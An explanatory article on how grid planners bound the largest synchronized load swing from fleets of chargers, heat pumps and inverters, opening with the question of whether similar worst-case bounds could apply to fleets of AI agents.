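# Worst-case analysis for fleets of grid devices and for open-ended AI agents

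## What is being bounded, and what makes a bound possible?

Worst-case analysis finds the largest effect a system could have, without predicting what the system will do. Engineers use it where a rare event would do great damage, and one of its simplest applications is to electricity grids. Homes are acquiring electric car chargers and heat pumps, and software controls many of these devices and can switch on a large number of them at the same moment. A planner can calculate the largest possible jump in demand from the number of devices and the maximum power each can draw, without understanding the software.

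AI agents raise the same kind of question about how much damage many of them could do together. Companies now run AI models that browse the web, write code, send messages and trade shares on people's behalf. Many of these agents run on a handful of models, so a single flaw or misleading message could cause many of them to do the wrong thing at once. Manufacturers print a power rating on a heat pump, but AI agents have no comparable rating. Seeing exactly what the rating contributes to the grid calculation helps us judge whether something else could take its place.

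### Heat pumps, chargers and agents

A heat pump is either off or drawing power from the grid, up to a limit called its rated power. A device's rated power is the most it can draw or deliver by design, as stated by its manufacturer. A home car charger is much the same. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), which the British start-up wrote for the operator of Great Britain's transmission grid, gives 7 kilowatts (kW) as the typical rated power. Some chargers can also feed power from the car's battery back to the grid, so they have a limit in each direction.

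The *action space* of a device or agent is the set of things it can do at a given moment. For a heat pump, that means every power level from zero up to its rating, including levels its owner would never pick. An *envelope* is a known outer limit on the effect a device or agent can have, whatever it does. An envelope can exist even where nobody has listed the actions. For example, according to Sygensys, the fuse where the supply enters a British house is rated at 100 amperes or less, which corresponds to about 23 kW. Whatever mixture of ovens, showers and chargers the family owns, the house can't go on drawing much more than 23 kW, because the fuse will blow.

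An *AI agent* is an AI model that chooses its own next step in a loop and acts through tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating, and reserves the word "agent" for systems that have one. The model does the planning. Ordinary software around it turns the model's output into an action, such as opening a web page, and passes the outcome back to the model as new input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools.

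An everyday example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, shows why the loop matters. A Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Nobody wrote down these steps in advance. What the agent does after reading the policy depends on the policy's terms, so a different shop would have led to different steps.

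Dots, which OpenAI has opened to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, can also send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the owner connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each one works from its own computer in the cloud. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, and with permission a Dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop. When a Dot looks for ways to help without having a task, it has read-only access to the owner's connected apps, and actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automatic review.

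Inside companies, the use of agents in mid-2026 was more cautious. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found two main patterns. Some agents helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. Others were narrowly confined and processed documents or answered customers' queries. Firms seldom connected their agents to one another on purpose.

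The numbers in AI trading are already similar to those that grid planners work with. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that agents of various kinds were by then making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. Far fewer than 29 million people were using them. Some 150,000 had opened accounts for agents with an earlier, more technical tool. But the demonstration Roberts saw offered only three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and he raised the possibility that agents might move into or out of an asset together.

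A *fleet* is many devices, or many AI agents, in service at the same time and able to act together. They can act together without communicating or planning to. A thousand chargers with the same timer setting will act together, as will a thousand agents whose shared model interprets the same news in the same way.

### The basic sum

Supply and demand on a grid have to match closely at every moment. Operators can prepare for high demand that builds up over an evening, but a load step, an almost instant change in total demand, is harder to handle because generators elsewhere have to make up the difference within seconds. So the quantity to bound is the fleet's swing, the difference between its total power just before some moment and just after it.

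The notation in Mukhi, Loho and Abate (2025), in *Exact Characterization of Aggregate Flexibility via Generalized Polymatroids*, is convenient here. Each device has a lower and an upper limit on its power. Power is positive when the device consumes and negative when it feeds the grid, and the fleet's power is the sum of the devices' powers. Suppose device number *i* draws *aᵢ* before the moment in question and *bᵢ* after it. Both figures lie between that device's limits, *minᵢ* and *maxᵢ*, so the change *bᵢ − aᵢ* can't be larger than *maxᵢ − minᵢ*. Adding up over all *n* devices gives

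**swing ≤ (max₁ − min₁) + (max₂ − min₂) + … + (maxₙ − minₙ)**

The same argument with the signs reversed covers a sudden fall in demand.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 heat pumps, each rated at 3 kW. Each can draw between zero and 3 kW, so its power can change by at most 3 kW and the fleet's by at most 3,000 kW, or 3 megawatts (MW). A 7 kW charger that only charges can change by 7 kW. One that also feeds power back can go from drawing 7 kW to delivering 7 kW, a change of 14 kW, or twice its rating. Sygensys makes the same point and adds that the reversal can take less than 20 milliseconds.

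| Device | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest swing of one | Largest swing of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 0 kW | 3 kW | 3 kW | 3 MW |
| Charger, charging only | 0 kW | 7 kW | 7 kW | 7 MW |
| Charger, both directions | −7 kW | 7 kW | 14 kW | 14 MW |

The same method works for mixed fleets. A district with 1,000 of the heat pumps and 1,000 of the two-way chargers has a largest swing of 17 MW.

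The derivation does not depend on why a device changes its power, or on whether its neighbours change theirs for the same reason. This is the most useful property of the sum, as a comparison with the ordinary statistical estimate shows. Suppose each of the 1,000 heat pumps is on half the time, independently of the others. Average demand is then 1.5 MW, and the standard deviation is only about 47 kW, because the random variations mostly cancel. Demand will stay within 150 kW of the average more than 99 percent of the time. Anyone who watched this fleet for a month could reasonably conclude that a 3 MW swing would never happen.

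Network design relies on diversity, the engineers' term for the way demand spreads out because devices don't all run at once. Sygensys reports that planners typically allow about 3.5 kW for a 7 kW charger. But diversity depends on how devices behave, which can change overnight. If an electricity tariff drops at midnight, chargers that follow prices start at midnight. A dip in grid voltage can make many chargers stop together, and a company that manages charging for its customers can send one command to tens of thousands of cars. After any of these events, the independence assumption is false and the 150 kW figure no longer holds. The 3 MW figure still holds because it already allows for perfect synchronization, when the "≤" in the formula becomes "=".

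This makes the figure a *worst-case bound*, a number that the total effect of a fleet cannot exceed, however its members' choices are correlated. It doesn't measure how likely that effect is. The heat pumps would produce the full 3 MW only if every one of them were off at one moment and at full power the next, which may never happen in the life of the equipment. We can't tell from the sum whether anyone should pay to protect against such an event.

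The bound can also be too high for physical reasons. A car with a full battery can't begin charging, whatever its charger's rating. Once stored energy is taken into account, what a device can do at nine o'clock depends on what it did at eight. The fleet's exact capability over a whole day is then a Minkowski sum, the set of all totals you can get by picking one feasible day-long schedule for each device and adding the schedules. Computing such sums is intractable in general, but Mukhi and colleagues found a structure in battery-like devices that makes the exact answer manageable if the batteries charge without losses. *Preference-Oriented Aggregation of Heterogeneous Distributed Energy Resources for Reserve Dispatch* (2026) still treats the exact sum as impractical for a varied collection of devices and uses an inner approximation, which leaves out some schedules that the fleet could follow.

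This difficulty does not affect the basic bound. Ignoring the batteries' energy limits only adds possibilities, so the resulting figure may be too high but never too low. That is acceptable for a ceiling on harm, but not for a company that sells its customers' flexibility to a grid operator, because it would be promising power that the devices may not deliver. A planner can therefore get a valid ceiling using only two numbers for each device.

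### What the sum needs

Throwing away that much information works only because three conditions hold, and on a grid they hold so naturally that people rarely state them.

*The unit cannot enlarge its own range of actions.* Software decides when a heat pump runs, but neither the software nor a hacker who takes it over can make a 3 kW machine draw 30 kW. Sygensys lists programming errors, mistimed tariffs and malicious actors among the possible causes of load steps, and all of them operate within the existing limits. People can change those limits. A household that replaces a one-way charger with a two-way model doubles that charger's contribution. But this takes a purchase and an installation, which somebody can record, and the planner can then redo the sum. The sum would be wrong if a charger could acquire a new way of drawing power by itself between counts.

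*Each action has a known maximum effect, and all the effects are measured in the same unit.* Heating a house and charging a car are different services, but the load each puts on the grid is measured in kilowatts, and someone has measured the maximum for each. Whether this condition holds depends on which effect one wants to bound. If the planner cared about hardship to households instead of load, the same fleet would have no worst-case figure, because there is no agreed scale for adding a cold bedroom to an uncharged car. Robinhood's customers can set a dollar limit on how much their agents trade at a time, so this one kind of action has something like a rating. It is much less clear what maximum to assign to an agent's ability to send email.

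*There is a rule for combining the effects.* For power, the rule is addition. A thousand heat pumps drawing 3 kW each draw 3,000 kW in total, however they are arranged. Other rules also work if someone knows the rule and can calculate its largest possible value. No bound is possible when two acts that are harmless separately can do serious damage together and nobody can say in advance how much.

Even on a grid, the rule combines only the power of the devices counted, and the disturbance they cause may set off other equipment. Sygensys describes an event in Texas in May 2021, when a fault at a single power plant led solar installations up to 200 miles away to cut their output by more than 1,100 MW. If those installations had been part of the fleet under study, the sum would already have included their response, because each one's range includes dropping to zero. A planner who had left them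 out would have had a bound that was correct for the devices counted but did not cover the lost solar output.

Each of these conditions is harder to meet for an AI agent with a cloud computer, a mailbox and several thousand apps. The owner of a fleet of such agents may still need a worst-case figure, like the 3 MW for the heat pumps, if only to decide how many agents to run and how much money to hold in reserve. The owner could try to restore the conditions by limiting each agent or giving the whole fleet a single shared budget. Other options are to test the agents for rare behaviour, look for a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require a list of actions, or plan for a chosen set of disasters, as insurers do. Which of these, if any, gives a number that still holds when all the agents go wrong together?

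## How do grid planners calculate the largest synchronized load swing?

Planners can add up device ratings for a country as they do for a district, but the national total is far larger than any swing an operator expects to see. They therefore multiply it by the share of devices that might switch at the same moment. They then convert this power into a change in the grid's frequency, because a fast change can make other equipment disconnect. To estimate how long a swing could last, they also need to know how much energy each device can take or give.

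### From chargers to gigawatts

The starting formula is

**load step = number of devices × rated power × share that switches together**

Sygensys calculated such a swing for electric cars in its Project REV study. In 2021, the British grid operator forecast that between 12 and 26 million electric vehicles would be in service in 2035. If each has a 7 kW charger and 2% of the chargers switch on together, the load rises by 12,000,000 × 7 kW × 0.02 = 1.68 gigawatts (GW) at the low end of the forecast and 3.64 GW at the high end. Sygensys rounds these to 1.7 and 3.6 GW and considers even the smaller one significantly more severe than the loss of supply on 9 August 2019, which cut off more than a million British customers.

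The 2% share is an unmeasured figure that illustrates how little coordination it would take. With a share of 100%, the same formula gives 84 to 182 GW, and only those figures are worst-case bounds for the forecast fleets. Sygensys also notes that if about 225,000 chargers stopped at once, the sudden change on the grid would be as large as if one of the two 1.6 GW reactors at the Hinkley Point C nuclear station failed. That number of chargers is less than 1% of the 30 million electric vehicles expected by the late 2030s.

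Whether 2% is high or low depends on what makes the chargers switch. People used to set timers by hand, and the clocks could be several minutes apart. Modern chargers take the time from the internet and are typically within a second of one another. In 2021 one British supplier was selling cheap electricity from 00:30, and Sygensys shows the grid's frequency moving abruptly at midnight and 00:30 one night that December, though it warns that this doesn't prove the tariff was responsible. Current chargers also tend to start charging immediately when they lose contact with the system that manages them, so an outage at one cloud provider could switch on a large group at once. A popular tariff or a big charging company could easily affect more than 2% of cars.

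The project's second report, National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging "REV"* (2022), shows how far the full sum exceeds normal charging demand. If every electric car forecast for the late 2030s charged at the same time, they would draw over 200 GW, about three times the network capacity of 68.9 GW given in the report. The forecast evening peak is at most 25 GW even with unmanaged charging, with about one car in eight charging at that moment.

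The low use of each charger helps explain the gap. Sygensys estimates that a typical private electric car in Britain uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. A 7 kW charger can deliver that in about 357 hours, so it sits idle for 96% of the year. National Grid ESO's report rules out the 200 GW in practice because of this diversity in charger use, but it acknowledges that demand could be exceptionally high when power returns after a cut lasting several days. Many batteries would be low by then, giving their owners reason to plug in at the same time.

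These forecasts are four or five years old, but more recent figures for public charging suggest that the multi-gigawatt range is still roughly right. According to *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation paper from the British energy department (DESNZ), the UK had over 88,500 public charging devices in February 2026, almost 20% more than a year earlier. The department expects demand for 250,000 to 550,000 public charge points in 2030. Even at only 7 kW each, these would have a combined rating of 1.75 to 3.85 GW, and forecourt chargers typically deliver 50 kW or more.

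### From gigawatts to hertz

To judge whether the grid can keep supplying power after a swing of a given number of gigawatts, the planner needs to know how the swing would affect the grid's frequency. The large generators on an alternating-current grid all spin in step, at a speed that corresponds in Britain to 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). Their heavy rotors store energy. When demand suddenly jumps, the extra power comes first from this stored energy, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. When demand suddenly drops, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

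The formula follows from school physics. The energy in a spinning rotor is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed removes about 2% of the energy. Let *P* be the size of the step and *E* the energy stored in all the rotors together. The step drains the fraction *P/E* of the stored energy each second, and the frequency falls by half that fraction. Since the frequency starts at 50 Hz,

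**initial rate of change = 50 × P ÷ (2 × E)**

Engineers call *E* the system's inertia and quote it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), equivalent here to gigawatt-seconds. With *P* in gigawatts, the answer is in hertz per second.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which now runs the British system, wants the frequency to change by no more than 0.5 Hz per second after the largest single loss it plans for, 1,800 MW of supply (*Frequency Risk and Control Report*, 2025). That requires 90 GVA·s of inertia, according to the formula (50 × 1.8 ÷ (2 × 90) = 0.5). The failure also removes the failed unit's own inertia, about 12 GVA·s, so NESO recommended a minimum of 102 GVA·s before any fault, down from 120. It estimated that the change would save £96 million a year.

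At this minimum, the spinning mass of the whole British system stores 102 GVA·s, or about 28,000 kWh. Fewer than 300 electric cars with 100 kWh batteries could store as much. Because this reserve is so small, operators have to work on a timescale of seconds.

Unlike a power station failure, a load step from chargers disconnects no generator, so all 102 GVA·s of inertia remain. The smaller REV step then gives 50 × 1.68 ÷ 204, or about 0.41 Hz per second, and the larger one gives about 0.89 Hz per second. By the same formula, a step of 2.04 GW would just reach NESO's limit of 0.5 Hz per second.

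| Event | 7 kW chargers switching | Load step | Initial rate at 102 GVA·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as one Hinkley Point C reactor | 229,000 | 1.60 GW | 0.39 Hz/s |
| 2% of 12 million | 240,000 | 1.68 GW | 0.41 Hz/s |
| Step that just reaches the 0.5 Hz/s limit | 291,000 | 2.04 GW | 0.50 Hz/s |
| 2% of 26 million | 520,000 | 3.64 GW | 0.89 Hz/s |

With two-way chargers, half as many are enough. If about 146,000 of them switched from full charging to full discharging, the frequency would rise at 0.5 Hz per second.

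The rate matters because many small generators have a relay that disconnects them when the frequency changes too fast. A rapid change is one sign that a generator has been cut off from the main grid, and a solar farm or small gas engine that keeps running after that could electrocute someone repairing the line. For years the relays were set to 0.125 Hz per second. National Grid ESO reports that during the August 2019 incident, 350 MW of small generators disconnected at this setting and related protection disconnected another 150 MW, when the grid badly needed the supply. The rules for new generators had already changed in 2018 to 1 Hz per second, sustained for half a second. By 2022, a programme to update older equipment had paid out £29 million across 8,845 sites.

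A step that produces 0.89 Hz per second is only slightly below the new setting of 1 Hz per second. The formula gives a national average, and the rate can briefly be noticeably higher in some regions. In National Grid ESO's simulations, generators far from the original fault disconnected, and each disconnection increased the shortfall for the remaining generators. Relying on the gap between 0.89 and 1 would therefore be risky.

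The formula holds only at the start of the disturbance. If a rate of 0.89 Hz per second continued, the frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz within a second, but NESO pays for batteries and other fast resources that begin to respond almost at once. The calculation also assumes that every charger switches at the same instant. Sygensys counts any load change within ten seconds as a step, and a change spread over ten seconds gives the fast resources much more time to act. Older loads such as motors and heaters help steady the grid by drawing less power as the frequency or voltage drops, but car chargers mostly keep drawing the same amount.

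### How long a swing can last

In the calculation so far, every device can run at full power indefinitely, but a car stops charging when its battery is full. Suppose one million cars with 7 kW chargers each need 14 kWh to fill up, roughly two days of ordinary driving. If they all start together, they draw 7 GW for two hours, and then the demand falls to zero.

Mukhi and colleagues describe this kind of limit with a *flexibility set*. If the night is divided into steps of, for example, one hour, a charging schedule lists the car's power in each hour. The car's flexibility set contains every schedule that meets two conditions. In each hour, the power must stay between a lower and an upper limit, both of which are zero when the car is away from home. At the end of each hour, the running total of energy must be between the least the car needs by then and the most its battery can hold.

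Suppose our cars are at home for eight hours. Each could charge at 7 kW for the first two hours only, at 1.75 kW throughout, or at full power in the first and last hours only. The flexibility set contains these schedules and infinitely many others.

The simplest way to estimate what the whole fleet can do is to add up the cars' maximum powers for each hour, which gives 7 GW in each of the eight hours. This ignores the batteries, so it allows 56 GWh of charging when the cars need only 14. The result is an outer bound, a set that contains everything the fleet can do along with some things it can't. Adding the total energy as a second limit tightens the bound and, for identical cars, makes it exact. Any fleet schedule that never exceeds 7 GW and adds up to 14 GWh is possible, because we can divide it equally among the million cars without breaking any car's limits.

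The two totals are no longer enough when the cars differ. Suppose half the cars need 7 kWh and the other half need 21 kWh. The fleet still has a maximum power of 7 GW and still needs 14 GWh. But if all the cars start together, half of them are full after one hour, and the other half can continue at 3.5 GW for two more hours. A planner who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the fleet could draw 7 GW for two hours. To exclude that schedule, the planner has to add a limit that the fleet can take at most 10.5 GWh in any two hours.

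The exact set of fleet schedules is the Minkowski sum of the cars' flexibility sets, and such sums are hard to compute. Each flexibility set is a many-sided shape with one dimension for every time step, and each flat side is a limit on the car's schedule. The sum of two such shapes can have sides that neither of them had. With thousands of different devices and dozens of time steps, the number of sides can become unmanageable. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

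Mukhi and colleagues got round this by proving that the flexibility sets of cars and batteries are shapes called *generalized polymatroids*. Each side of such a shape sets a minimum or maximum on the total energy used in some set of hours, which need not be consecutive. The maximum must also show diminishing returns, so that an extra hour adds less when the set already contains many hours. A car meets this condition because it gains 7 kWh from each extra hour until it is nearly full and then gains nothing.

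Shapes of this family are easy to add because no new kind of side appears. For each set of hours, the fleet's maximum is the sum of the cars' maximums, and the same goes for the minimums. In the mixed fleet, a car can take the smaller of two amounts in any *k* hours: 7*k* kWh, or the energy it needs. Adding up over the fleet gives

- any one hour: 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 GWh
- any two hours: 3.5 + 7 = 10.5 GWh
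- any three hours or more: 3.5 + 10.5 = 14 GWh

The first number in each sum comes from the half million cars that need 7 kWh, and the second from those that need 21 kWh. The limit on two hours, which we had to spot ourselves earlier, now comes out automatically.

A day of 48 half-hours still has about 280 trillion sets of half-hours, too many to write out a limit for each. Mukhi and colleagues instead use combinatorial optimization to find the best schedule without listing them all, then a further procedure to divide that schedule among the cars. They assume that batteries are lossless, which is harmless for fleets that only charge, since the planner can build a constant loss into each car's figures.

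Even with the energy limits, the first jump can be the full 7 GW. But the limits let an operator calculate how long the extra load will last, and so how long its reserves must last. Identical cars that start charging together will also stop together, so two hours after the 7 GW rise, the operator would face a 7 GW fall.

Among these limits, physical ones such as battery size are safer to rely on than habits such as the hours when cars are at home. A planner who sets the fleet's power to zero at six in the evening because most people are usually still driving is again assuming diversity.

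### Spreading the start

The cheapest way to deal with a large step in load is to spread it over time. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each new home or workplace charger in Great Britain to wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its power. By default, the wait is up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. The charger must also support waits of up to 1,800 seconds, and a company can change the maximum remotely.

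The larger REV step of 3.6 GW would arrive over ten minutes at the default setting, or 360 MW a minute, and over thirty minutes at the longest setting, or 120 MW a minute. Sygensys cites an occasion when three of the cables that link Britain to neighbouring grids changed their flows together, by about 2,050 MW in total and at up to 275 MW a minute. This moved the frequency just outside its normal operating range. The thirty-minute setting would keep the chargers well below that rate, but the ten-minute setting would exceed it. Some forecasts contained 20 GW of charging, which would rise by 2 GW a minute even if spread over ten minutes. Sygensys describes that as far beyond what the control room could manage in 2022.

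The rule also has gaps. The owner can cancel the delay each time, and the delay doesn't apply while a charger is providing a fast response service to the grid. Some cars start or stop charging on their own timers, independently of the charger.

A more basic limitation is that the random delay makes a large step much less likely but does not lower the worst-case bound. With 520,000 chargers and a ten-minute window, about 870 start in a typical second, give or take about 30, and together they add roughly 6 MW. That calculation is reliable as long as the chargers choose their delays independently. If a programming mistake gave every unit of a popular model the same random number, all of those units would start at once.

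### Counting what one company controls

The share of devices that switch together is the least reliable number in the calculation. The British government has found a way to avoid guessing it for one kind of failure, in which an attacker takes over a company that controls chargers remotely. The devices that can switch together are then the ones the company controls, which can be counted.

A bill now before Parliament uses such a count to decide which companies must meet the cyber security rules for essential services. The threshold is 300 MW of "potential electrical control". DSIT and DESNZ's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) defines this as the maximum total flow of electricity into and out of all the relevant appliances that a company manages. These appliances include electric heating and batteries as well as cars and their chargers.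 The UK Government's factsheet *Large load controllers* says the figure should come from the capacity stated by each appliance's manufacturer.

This is the basic sum from the previous section, written into law. DESNZ says that average use doesn't count, and that a company must include any load it has the technical ability to control, even if it never does so. It accepts that the result will be too high for some companies, but prefers this method because every company can calculate it the same way. Its example of a company over the threshold has more than 6,000 public chargers of 50 kW each. A company with 7 kW home chargers would need about 43,000 to reach the threshold.

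On its own, a 300 MW step is modest. At 102 GVA·s of inertia, it changes the frequency by about 0.07 Hz per second. DESNZ chose the figure with NESO for a day when the grid is already vulnerable. The factsheet describes such a day, when malware disables a company that manages 500 MW and its customers' demand suddenly drops.

I would question two features of the count, or at least how people may interpret it. First, DESNZ adds up nameplate capacities, so a two-way 7 kW charger would presumably count as 7 kW, although it can swing by 14 kW. A company just under the threshold could then cause a swing of almost 600 MW. Second, DESNZ counts each company separately, but a price signal or a failed cloud service could affect several at once. DESNZ quotes an estimate that 11 organisations would be in scope in the first year. Eleven companies at the threshold would control 3.3 GW between them, well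 above the 2.04 GW that reaches NESO's limit. Firms that only send out tariff data or software updates fall outside the rules.

The threshold isn't yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would return to the bill on 7 December. DESNZ expected it to be in force around autumn 2027 and companies to fully meet the new security profile by the end of 2029. Smaller companies that control home appliances will need a licence instead. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out plans to open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory a year later.

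The same arithmetic applies to rooftop solar panels, which are not on the bill's list of appliances. Their inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, often connect to the manufacturer over the internet. A 2025 study by the engineering consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe estimated that 3 GW of compromised inverter capacity could seriously disturb the European grid. At 5 kW per house, that is 600,000 houses.

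Inverters have already come close to causing a large synchronized swing without any attacker. German rules once required every solar inverter to shut down immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much supply, so the rule was sensible when it covered a few thousand roofs. But the inverters eventually produced several gigawatts together. According to DNV, as quoted by Sygensys, losing them all at once could have removed significantly more power than all of Europe kept ready to balance the loss.

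## Do grid planners protect against the full calculated worst case?

Grid planners do not protect against the full calculated worst case. A planner can calculate that 12 million chargers switching on together would add 84 GW of load, but no operator holds 84 GW in reserve. The British operator, NESO, prepares for the sudden loss of the largest single source of power, which will reach 1.8 GW when new plants connect. For larger events, it relies on their rarity and on an automatic scheme that cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

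### Choosing which events to survive

Grid operators plan for a list of *credible contingencies*, which are severe events they have decided the system must survive, such as the failure of a large generator or a short circuit on a transmission line. Bell (2026) explains why in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for the energy regulator Ofgem. In principle, an engineer could multiply the probability of each possible disturbance by the harm it would cause and add up the results, but this is extremely difficult for a national grid because there are so many disturbances and so many states the grid could be in when they occur. Operators instead follow a written standard that lists events and limits the harm each may cause.

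The British standard allows more harm from rarer events. If a fault disables both circuits of an overhead line, the standard allows up to 1,500 MW of demand to lose supply. In storms, which can make line faults a thousand times more likely, the limit drops to 300 MW if this doesn't cost much.

A "credible" event is therefore one that an operator has agreed to pay to protect against, and events outside the list still happen. The Australian operator AEMO classes the simultaneous loss of two large generating units as "non-credible". AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) lists three such losses between October 2025 and February 2026.

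Holding reserves for every charger would cost far more than anyone now spends on such protection. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost of an extra 200 MW of fast response, mostly from batteries that reach full output in about a second, at £3.2 million a year. At that rate, 84 GW would cost about £1.4 billion a year, eight times NESO's whole estimated budget for managing frequency risk. There aren't enough batteries to provide that much response either. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), NESO bought an average of about 1.2 GW of this service in September 2025. The reserves would also protect against an event that drivers' ordinary habits make very unlikely.

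### What Britain secures and what it leaves

NESO divides sudden losses into three classes:

- **Single-unit losses.** One generator, wind farm or undersea cable fails. Small generators may also disconnect because the frequency then changes too fast for their protection.
- **Network faults.** A fault on the transmission network cuts off one or more units. Small generators nearby may disconnect because of a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage.
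- **Simultaneous events.** Two or more units fail together, or so close together that the operator has no time to recover in between.

NESO secures every single-unit loss, meaning it buys enough inertia and fast response to keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz afterwards. It estimates that this costs £170 million a year. It takes no additional action to cover every event in the other two classes, but the protection it already buys covers most of them.

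In NESO's model, covering all simultaneous events would add only £20 million a year to costs. But that figure assumes that prices would stay the same even though NESO would at times need up to 3 GW of fast response, far more than the market can supply. NESO concluded that covering all simultaneous events would be poor value and recommended a fixed extra amount instead.

| Extra fast response | Extra cost a year | Frequency falls to 49.2 Hz | Frequency falls to 48.8 Hz |
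|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | once in 7 years | once in 26 years |
| 100 MW | £1.6m | once in 13 years | once in 29 years |
| 200 MW (recommended) | £3.2m | once in 23 years | once in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.8m | once in 28 years | once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.5m | once in 30 years | once in 32 years |

The first 200 MW reduces the expected number of falls to 49.2 Hz from about 14 a century to about four. Another 200 MW would prevent only one more fall a century. The total cost with the recommended amount is £173 million a year.

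At 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start cutting off whole districts, in stages, to bring demand down to supply. A risk of once in 30 years means about a 29% chance of this in any decade. NESO has openly accepted this risk, which many people would consider substantial, because reducing it further costs more than NESO thinks it is worth.

### Where the probabilities come from

To estimate these risks, NESO calculates the largest loss the grid could absorb in each half-hour, given the inertia and fast response available. It then compares every event in its three classes with that limit and adds up the yearly probabilities of the events that exceed it. The limit comes from well-tested physics, but the probabilities are much less reliable, especially for simultaneous events, which are too rare and varied to model from their causes.

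In 2024, NESO assumed that a large simultaneous event would happen once in 20 years. After reviewing the events of 2019 to 2024, it changed this to once in 1.3 years. That was the main reason the estimated risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz, before any extra response, rose from once in 27 years to once in seven. The grid had not suddenly become less secure. A worst-case bound contains no probabilities, so revising how often an event is expected to happen doesn't change it.

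The figure of once in 30 years for 48.8 Hz depends even more on judgement. NESO calculated from six years of observations that the very largest simultaneous events would occur once in 272 years. It sensibly distrusted such a long extrapolation and assumed once in 30 years instead. Because NESO also expects an event of this size to push the frequency below 48.8 Hz, the published risk seems to be largely the assumption it put into the model.

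The automatic scheme has operated twice since the industry's privatisation in 1990, in May 2008 and August 2019, which is too few times to settle the matter. If the true rate were once in 30 years, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of two or more events in 35 years.

Ofgem asked Bell whether the risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz was as low as once in 23 years. He found this "impossible to answer" from what NESO had published. He also pointed out that NESO's model gives the whole country a single frequency, so it can't represent a region where the frequency changes faster than average.

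A common cause can make joint failures far more likely than if each were independent, as with chargers on one tariff. Bell notes that correlated outages played a part every time the automatic scheme operated in the past 20 years, and he lists smart devices that respond to one price signal as a possible cause of future events. He understands that their effect is already visible in frequency records but still too small to require much extra reserve.

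Bell nevertheless agreed with NESO's general approach and thought Britain could run with less inertia without undue risk. Ofgem at first declined to approve the policy, in December 2025, because NESO had not shown in enough numerical detail that the balance between cost and remaining risk was right (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025). NESO supplied a fuller explanation in March 2026, and Ofgem approved the policy on 28 May in a second decision under the same title (2026). The estimates of once in 23 and once in 30 years were the same, but NESO had explained its assumptions better and slowed the reduction in inertia, with at least ten weeks at 110 GVA·s before the final step to 102.

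### What the power sum leaves out

Even a planner who knew exactly how much power might appear or disappear could not predict how the event would end. On 9 August 2019, a brief short circuit on one British overhead line caused the voltage to dip. Two large units disconnected when they should have kept running, and about 500 MW of small generation also disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the automatic scheme cut off more than a million customers.

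A planner could have used those generators' ratings to calculate how much power the grid could lose if they went offline. To predict that one short circuit would take so many of them offline, the planner would also have needed to know how their controls would behave. Low inertia was not an obvious cause, since the system had 210 GVA·s at the time, about twice the new minimum.

The automatic scheme has a similar problem. When it cuts off a district, it also cuts off the solar panels and other generators there, which makes the shortage worse. NESO last reviewed the scheme fully in 2001 and planned to begin another review in 2026.

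Voltage played a still larger part in the blackout of 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost all their load (25,638 MW and 5,900 MW). Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the official findings in March. Its expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain.

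pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* gives the order of events. Fluctuating voltage and oscillations led many generators to shut down, particularly solar and wind plants, and then high voltage disconnected more and more of them. A generator that disconnects can no longer help to hold the voltage down, so each loss may bring on the next. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe's shared grid to involve such a cascade with rising voltage.

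Adding up kilowatts can't reveal this danger, because voltage varies from place to place and depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without delivering net energy. A device can stay within its rated power and still contribute to a voltage that disconnects nearby devices. Small devices were involved in Spain too. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many solar inverters had disconnected because of high voltage. Small installations can disconnect for this reason even when the voltage on the transmission network is within its limits.

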